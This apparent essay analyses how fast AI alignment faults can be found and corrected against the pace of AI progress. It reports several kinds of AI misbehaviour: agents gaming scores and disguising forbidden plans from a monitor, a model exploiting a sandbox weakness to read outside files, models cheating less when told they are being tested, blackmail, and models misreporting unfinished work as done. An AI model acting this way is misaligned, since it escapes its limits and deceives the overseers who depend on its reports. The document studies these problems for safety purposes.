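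### How quickly automated researchers can find a fix

In the Claude cases, it is hard to tell how much of the time went into finding a fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured the search for a fix separately in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave AI agents ten known failures, including flattery, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, to correct in small open models.

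Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking, and then the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before they tried again. A run ended after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores stopped improving.

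Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark, (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 would be 75% of the possible improvement. They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

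The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks, 40% for hallucination and 26% for flattery, with the other failures falling between the highest and lowest figures. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Closing 26% of the gap is still far from a cure, and the 96% result on reward-hacking benchmarks came from a model with two billion parameters, so it doesn't show that anyone can remove 96% of the hacking from a frontier model.

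For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. But the ability to make 150 attempts in two days is what matters for the correction time. The agents also cost roughly $4 an hour each, against $150 for a researcher.

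A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and checking would take longer if they were.

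A further experiment came closer to normal practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours making training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that finding a fix can take only days, even for a large model, if the audit detects the fault. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model might well undergo afterwards.

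The main limitation is that people had already noticed, defined and built tests for all ten failures. New or rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Speed also depends on how quickly a failure appears. If each attempt needed three days of work before the failure could appear, five agents making 30 attempts each would need 90 days instead of two. More agents could work in parallel, but each would have fewer earlier results to learn from.

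### Visible faults and hidden faults

A fault is *visible* if ordinary use or an existing test soon reveals it, as with GPT-4o's flattery. It is *hidden* if it can persist unrecognised, perhaps because it is rare, the model disguises it, or nobody has thought to test for it. A hidden fault becomes visible when someone builds a good test, as Anthropic did for credential guessing.

Speeding up the work that follows detection cuts the total correction time by a much larger share when people notice the fault quickly. Suppose that diagnosing, retraining, checking and releasing together take 60 days, and that automation cuts this to 10. A fault that people notice in three days then takes 13 days to correct instead of 63, while one that goes unnoticed for 300 days takes 310 instead of 360. For hidden faults, most of the total is the time it takes to notice them. For visible faults, the total ranges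 from days for a rollback to months for a retrained model.

If a fault occurs in a share p of runs, and people review m runs a day and recognise the fault in a share q of the cases they see, the expected wait to notice it is 1/(p × m × q) days. With one fault in 10,000 runs, 1,000 reviews a day and a 50% chance of recognising the fault, the expected wait is 20 days. If the chance of recognising it is only 5%, the wait grows to 200 days.

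A fault in Fable 5 shows how this happens. A company testing Fable 5.1 for Anthropic found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had used a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. The testers then searched their older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 on 9 June, and the incident appeared in the system card of 1 September. If the company tested Fable 5 around its launch, the evidence could have gone unnoticed in its records for up to 12 weeks. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity because the model altered nothing and didn't hide what it had done. The testers fixed the sandbox but did not change the model.

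A model that does disguise its behaviour is harder to catch. In peralice's tests, which offered models tempting ways to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10% of the time on average, while Opus 5.5, the next best, cheated about 30% of the time. Some of the Fable 5.2 cases looked at first like grader mistakes, but the model had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A hurried reviewer would have let this pass, which means a low q in the formula.

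If a model recognises that it is being tested, p can also fall. In one of these environments, peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A fivefold drop in p makes the expected wait to see the fault five times as long. This hardly matters for a fault this common, which still turns up about once in 14 runs at 7%, but it could add months for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

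For the newest Claude system card, Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. But a clean audit is weaker evidence than it was when Leike judged the effect of test awareness to be minor.

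Noticing a problem may well get slower. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues anticipated in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

### Correction times by type of fault

Each time below comes from a single case, so it is more useful as a starting point than as an average. When a developer has published only release dates, the time includes the wait for the next model's release.

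| Type of fault | Example | Time to notice | Time to correct after that | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change that users can see | Flattery in GPT-4o | 3 days | About 2 days for a rollback; probably weeks or months for a retrained model | Retraining and releasing |
| Known fault with benchmarks, in a small model | The ten failures in Chen and colleagues | Already known | Up to 48 hours for a partial fix, not counting release | Searching for a training method |
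| Known fault with a working audit, in a frontier model | Blackmail by Claude models | Already known | About 4 months from one model generation to the next | Training and releasing the next model |
| Loophole in the training tasks | Credential guessing by Claude models | Unknown, but other Claude models already had the habit | At least 10 weeks from the faulty model's release to the next one | Probably noticing |
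| Rare action that leaves a record | Fable 5 reading files outside its sandbox | Up to about 12 weeks | Unknown for the model; the testers repaired the sandbox | Noticing |
| Fault that appears only outside tests | Scheming | No upper limit | At least as long as for a visible fault | Noticing |

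## Estimate the pace of progress and count the corrections that fit

A four-month correction is quick if AI barely changes in four months, and slow if it changes a lot. What matters is how many corrections fit between the capability level AI has already reached and some more dangerous level:

corrections = time between the two levels ÷ correction time

The cases of flattery, blackmail and credential guessing give rough estimates of the correction time. Estimating the time between two levels requires a measure of progress and a forecast of whether progress will speed up. As of late 2026, people disagree about both.

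### Progress on benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for comparing models released years apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

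At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 5 points in four months, roughly how long Anthropic took to replace Opus 4 with the better-behaved Sonnet 4.5. Those 5 points are a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's trend line predicts a best score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to the group's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. This is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend, but one model is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

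Even the 2024 acceleration depends on the choice of measure. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that three of four measures began rising roughly two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't been training for such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration reflects what developers chose to train for.

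The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in a 2026 LessWrong comment that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and progress in Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but the frontier as a whole never sped up twice. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research, but it could also be the effect of reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The two explanations imply different forecasts, because a one-off gain from a new training method doesn't compound.

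### Progress in predicting text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. This average is the *loss*, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

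*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards.

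The recent steep fall in loss looks like the start of a takeoff, but it may be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. The older figures fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports a concern that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. He doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Nine months of data can't distinguish a catch-up from a lasting change, but if the steep fall continues through 2027, the catch-up explanation will become hard to believe.

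Loss and benchmark scores also don't always move together. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, accounted for much of the difference. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke its trend while the ECI and METR's own index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers tentatively suggest that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model that predicts text better may therefore not get a proportionally better score.

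### Why none of these figures is the speed of takeoff

Nobody knows which ECI score or which loss corresponds to the start or the end of takeoff. The ECI also doesn't measure danger, which depends on a model's access as well as its ability. The loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

The causes of progress are a third kind of evidence. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability from the same amount of computing power, or *compute*. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. Anyone who estimates the pace by counting chips will therefore miss much of the progress.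 But algorithmic progress is an input to takeoff, and a lab can become much more efficient while still far from superhuman AI.

The measurements are also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are among those becoming difficult to test. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast progress from self-reinforcing progress. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to larger improvements in the next development cycle. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1.

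### How AI could speed up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It adds that no system can yet design its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable.

Estimates of how much AI already helps researchers vary. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around four times at Anthropic and around two times in another survey, and notes that both reports include strong cautions about these claims. In METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa makes an indirect estimate from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Research output grows less than code output because people do more of the tasks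 that have become easier.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

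Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50%. Researchers who work faster want to run more experiments, so a company has good reason to buy more compute at the same time, and some of the progress then comes from that compute. One model he uses makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour but compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. It speeds up by a factor of 4 only if compute quadruples too.

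### Diminishing returns

Better AI can do more research, and the research produces better AI. But ideas also get harder to find. Which effect wins depends on a number that Davidson, whose three-year forecast came up earlier, calls *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

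If research inputs grow by 50% a year and efficiency by 60%, r is 1.2.

Once AI does all the research, the inputs are AI systems. On fixed hardware, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If r is 1, the pace is constant, and if r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long. An r above 1 produces a *software intelligence explosion*. With r at 2 and a first doubling in four months, an infinite number of later doublings would fit into the following ten months. That's impossible, so the model has to break down at some limit on how good software can get.

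Estimates of r may be too high because they come from years in which companies were also buying far more compute, and some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient, and this lower figure is the relevant one for an explosion on fixed hardware.

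Davidson considers the effect small. When growth rates are measured in logarithms, as they should be, the correction in his example lowers r by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if r were 3, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and change the forecast from an explosion to progress that slows down. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how precise a forecast must be when r is near 1.

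### Compute, data and other bottlenecks

The larger dispute is over how much experiments limit the pace. An AI researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for training runs. In Tadepalli's formula, with compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 12.6 times. The formula assumes that labour can partly substitute for compute, for instance through better-chosen experiments. If the two are strong complements, so that each is nearly useless without the other, the same increase might not double the pace.

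Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in one reasonable model but complements in another that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and none come from a period when AI did most of the research.

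Data may be another bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this is also true of frontier models, AI researchers would have to find or produce good data as well as clever algorithms. However, the largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 operations, far below frontier scale.

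*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, combines these effects. It examines when AI could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour or training compute, and warns against assuming that fully automating research guarantees this. In a summary (METR, 2026), two of the economists write that the most uncertain link is how much better models speed up algorithmic progress. They list shortages of data, compute and experiments that could stall an acceleration, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. An "extended and rapid acceleration" remains possible.

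### Two forecasts

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses this reasoning to estimate how likely rapid progress is once AI has fully automated AI research. It assumes that automation initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, that r is initially between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software running on fixed hardware gradually approaches a limit to how far it can improve. Under these assumptions, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

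The range for r includes both a fizzle and a violent explosion, so the probabilities largely reflect how the forecasters spread their uncertainty across it. They also depend on full automation, which may not happen soon. The result is still useful for counting corrections. If each correction takes four months, there is time for nine in three years at the recent pace, but only three if the same progress takes one year.

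The AI Futures Model, from the group where Lifland works, begins earlier and also simulates the progress leading up to automation. In this model, AI first automates coding and then acquires the judgement to choose which research to do. Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters in February 2026. Its main prediction, according to METR, is 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That would leave six years, enough time for 18 corrections of four months each. Kwa made this forecast before most of the evidence from 2026 was available.

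Even a small share of work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still do 1% of the work and the other 99% takes no time, research can go at most 100 times as fast. If people do 10%, the maximum is 10 times.

### Counting the corrections

Suppose the harm a single decision can do has to rise a hundredfold before it becomes critical. That is about 6.6 doublings, since 2^6.6 is about 100. If the possible harm doubles every year and each correction takes a month, developers have about 6.6 years and can fit in about 80 corrections. If it doubles every month and corrections still take a month, they have less than seven months and can fit in about 7.

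| Possible harm per decision doubles every | Time to a hundredfold rise | One-month corrections | Four-month corrections | One-year corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6.6 years | 80 | 20 | 6.6 |
| Three months | 20 months | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Month | 6.6 months | 7 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The hundredfold figure is an illustration, because nobody has measured how quickly the harm from one decision is growing. The table shows that correction time matters as much as pace. Someone who expects harm to double every three months and faults to take a month to fix gets the same number of corrections as someone who expects yearly doublings and slower fixes.

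A count of seven means that developers can learn from the results of a fix and try again about seven times. This limit matters most for faults that nobody understands at the first attempt. Developers can still fix more than seven faults, because they can work on many at once and put all the fixes into one release.

### When the pace changes along the way

The table assumes a constant pace. Suppose instead that r is 2, that possible harm doubles whenever software efficiency does, and that the first doubling takes a year. The hundredfold rise then takes about three years, which leaves time for 37 one-month corrections instead of 80. Developers would get most of their practice on systems that can do little harm, with about 20 corrections in the first two doublings. They would have only about 4 in the last two, when possible harm rises from a quarter of the critical level to the full amount.

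Faster AI can also speed up corrections. In the earlier example, automation cut the work after a fault's detection from 60 days to 10. Suppose it also squeezes two years of progress into five months. About 11 corrections still fit for a fault that people notice in three days, but for one that goes unnoticed for 300 days, the count falls from 2 to less than half a correction. A fast takeoff may therefore leave enough time to correct visible faults but not hidden ones. A single estimate of the number of corrections can mislead, so it makes sense to count separately for the faults one is most worried about.

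### Choosing a slower pace

People can choose the pace of progress as well as forecast it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

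On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Unlike a fixed wait, each limit would last as long as the safeguards take, so in principle it allows any number of corrections. The plan also requires a way to measure how far AI exceeds human ability, and OpenAI suggests Pachocki's perplexity measure.

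Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects to a limit based on loss because loss misses much of what makes a model capable, laboratories could easily game the limit, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection bears directly on alignment because the reward hacking in the Claude models came from reinforcement learning. Loss would also be difficult to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, models split text into tokens differently, which affects the score. If one model divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens than another and predicts the whole text equally well, its loss per token is 11% higher.

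Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, the ECI at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as their overall frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. If this held for the leading laboratories, a 20-point rise in the ECI would take 33 months instead of 17, and about eight four-month corrections would fit instead of four. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to them, especially since a cap would lead companies to put all their effort into methods it doesn't cover.

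Tadepalli's analysis favours limits on research compute instead. In his formula, halving a laboratory's research compute slows its software progress by about 27%. If compute and labour are strong complements, and AI has made labour abundant, the slowdown would be closer to 50%. Uncertainty about how strongly they complement each other also makes an intelligence explosion hard to predict. For a regulator, a compute bottleneck would help by making the limits more effective.

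David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with thousands of employees can afford risk assessments more easily than a new one. But delaying the strongest models would hold back the leaders most, and it would add the same amount of time for corrections whatever anyone's motives were. The delay would only slow the laboratories that have to follow the rule. Once a laboratory outside it reaches the dangerous level, the extra corrections made by the others protect people only from the others' models.

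### What a wait of 60 to 90 days buys

Amodei's wait is long enough for two or three corrections if each takes a month. It covers half to three-quarters of a correction that takes about four months, like the one for the blackmail, and a quarter or less of one that takes a year. This fits Lifland's view that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, not a few months.

The wait can still be useful if people notice a fault during it but don't manage to fix it, because they can then decide not to let the model build its successor. In the earlier example, a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs and people review 1,000 runs a day. If reviewers recognise the fault half the time, they have a 95% chance of catching it within 60 days. If they recognise it only 5% of the time, the chance is 26% in 60 days and 36% in 90. Most of the wait's value would be lost without much more testing,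 since extending the wait by a month adds only ten percentage points, whereas reviewing ten times as many runs would raise the 60-day chance to 95%.

A fixed wait between models matters most when progress is fast. If possible harm doubles every month, developers have time for about 7 one-month corrections before it becomes critical. If every doubling required a new, much stronger model, and each had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, six waits would add 12 to 18 months, enough for 12 to 18 more corrections. If possible harm doubled every year, the same waits would add 12 to 18 corrections to the 80 that already fit. The benefit depends on how a law defines "much stronger". A laboratory that could get the same increase through twenty small steps, each just below the threshold, would never have to wait.

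## Find where people can no longer judge an AI's work

Counting corrections is useful only if each one moves the model in the right direction. In the cases of flattery, blackmail and credential guessing, people could read what the model had done and see that it was wrong. The fourth estimate is the point at which people can no longer judge this. Beyond that point, additional rounds of retraining may not help.

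### The argument from lost ground truth

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, set out the argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). The argument depends on *ground truth*, a reliably correct verdict on a piece of work. Ground truth is easy to get when a person can read a transcript and see whether the model misbehaved. Developers can then find a fault, change the training and check again. Hubinger therefore thinks that overseeing systems less clever than people shouldn't be very hard.

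A system smarter than its overseers may do things too complex for them to follow, with flaws too subtle for them to catch. Even if they suspect a flaw, they can't tell whether the next version has less of it or only hides it better.

The signal from raters fails when their mistakes lean in a direction that a model can learn. Random mistakes aren't enough to cause this. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. A majority of 101 raters will then be right about 98% of the time. But if one answer is wrong in a persuasive way, so that each rater picks the better one only 40% of the time, the same majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and hiring more raters will make things worse.

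Hubinger didn't think AI had reached the point where people could no longer judge its work. Some transcripts were so long that reviewers wanted a model's help, but people could still understand them. Faulty motives were easy to confirm because the misaligned models that researchers had caught wrote out their bad reasoning as they worked and misbehaved openly in staged scenarios.

Leike held much the same view in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He described current work as still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. They rely on this when they write training data, review transcripts and judge whether a fix has worked. Once people can no longer understand the output, he expects alignment research to feel like raising the score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

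Leike also reported that Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard, fuzzy tasks, which have no clear-cut right answer, for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels, or accepted answers, don't benefit from reasoning. A method that helps a supervisor think harder can't raise scores on those tasks. The tasks where it would help tend to lack labels, so nobody can measure the improvement. If he is right, a lack of ground truth is already slowing oversight research, well before models are superhuman at these tasks.

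### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the best example of a field where people can still judge an AI's work after its ability becomes superhuman. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

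Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A proof consists of small steps, and a program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Checking a proof doesn't require understanding the idea behind it, and the last step is no harder to check than the first. Developers can therefore reward a model for accepted proofs, and the reward remains correct however far the model surpasses human mathematicians.

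Length also stops being an obstacle to checking. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) covers an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version before the 1,147-page written proof was released. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem that Anthropic's new model built in 30 hours.

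People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If someone writes a definition wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But checking the definitions is usually far less work than checking the proof, so Lean reduces the part that needs human judgement to a size people can manage. Because Lean checks only truth, this reward gives a model no reason to choose interesting theorems or write proofs that people can learn from.

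Most automatic checks are weaker than this. A software test covers only the inputs somebody thought to include, and the model may be able to edit the test. A training signal based on such tests can fail at any level of ability, as the reward hacking in Claude models showed.

A high score on checkable problems also doesn't mean a model will do as well on other work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The model did much worse on everyday office work at Epoch AI.

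### Ordinary work, graded by hand

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI models do tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. At 65%, an editor or manager would reject the work or send it back. The unmet criteria may also be the hardest, since models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

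One of the failures is especially relevant to training. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would see a clear and rather interesting result, and would have to check the settings to find the mistake.

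In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. General benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to the quality of a model's hard-to-check work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

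Epoch AI's staff graded the work and found the faults, so people can still judge it. But careful grading takes time, and training needs many verdicts. If a developer wanted 100,000 verdicts and each took four hours, one expert would need 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. Developers therefore have to use quicker checks for most of their training. Those checks fail earlier as AI improves, because the training signal can reflect only what a reviewer notices in the time available.

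Faults in an AI's work may be getting harder to find, because a reviewer can't easily look for a fault that nobody can describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

The boundary can also move the other way. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Anyone at Epoch AI can tell whether a simple chart is right.

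### Work that looks better than it is

Ryan Greenblatt gave a more worrying account in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks, often leaving them to work alone for long periods. He found that they oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

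In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its parts could run asynchronously, with points where a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the rewrite, it said it hadn't.

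These failures don't seem to come purely from a lack of ability, which better models would fix, because the model could recognise the failure as soon as someone asked. Greenblatt saw this repeatedly. One model wrote a set of questions that gave away part of their own answers, and displayed a sample without comment. When asked whether it noticed any issues, it immediately named the flaw. Another ran a set-up script that printed errors, and reported that the job was done.

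Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He suspects the models learned a collection of habits that earned good scores, and he doesn't believe they are pursuing a plan of sabotage. He admits that he is partly guessing and can't always tell misalignment from lack of skill.

A numerical example shows how grading could produce such habits. Let *a* be the share of honest, complete attempts that graders accept, and *b* the share of incomplete but well-presented ones. Training favours honest work only while *a* is greater than *b*. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 40%, honest work is rewarded more than twice as often. Suppose the model then gets better at presentation and *b* rises to 85%. If the hard part of the task also goes visibly wrong in some honest attempts, *a* might fall to 80%. Skipping the hard part is then rewarded more often than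 trying it, so more training will teach the model to skip it.

Greenblatt's broader impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. This corresponds to *b* catching up with *a* in the example.

He also predicted how the behaviour would change within a year on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and checking may be little easier than doing the work. He also expected it to persist, though with less confidence, on tasks that need more than a fairly quick expert review with AI help.

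The year ends in April 2027, and the evidence so far supports him. Anthropic's count of clear-cut false reports in coding fell by about two-thirds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, which supports his optimism about faults that are easy to measure. On open-ended work, the token-budget mistake is the kind he described. An October article by David Owen and Lynette Bye for Epoch AI, on whether AI can automate AI research, is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds, tentatively, that frontier agents still struggle with open-ended research.

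Because of how he works, Greenblatt probably sees the problem more often than most users would. He expects it to be much rarer when someone works closely with a model on standard programming. But long, difficult, unsupervised tasks are also the ones developers most want to hand over.

### The limit for different kinds of task

Capability alone doesn't determine where the reward signal fails. A model far better than human experts can still receive correct rewards if its field has a reliable checker, and wrong rewards can appear even when a model's work is worse than a competent employee's.

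| Kind of task | Example | What can check it | When the training signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The Lean proof of a Yang-Mills result | A proof checker | If the formal statement is wrong; the prover's ability makes little difference |
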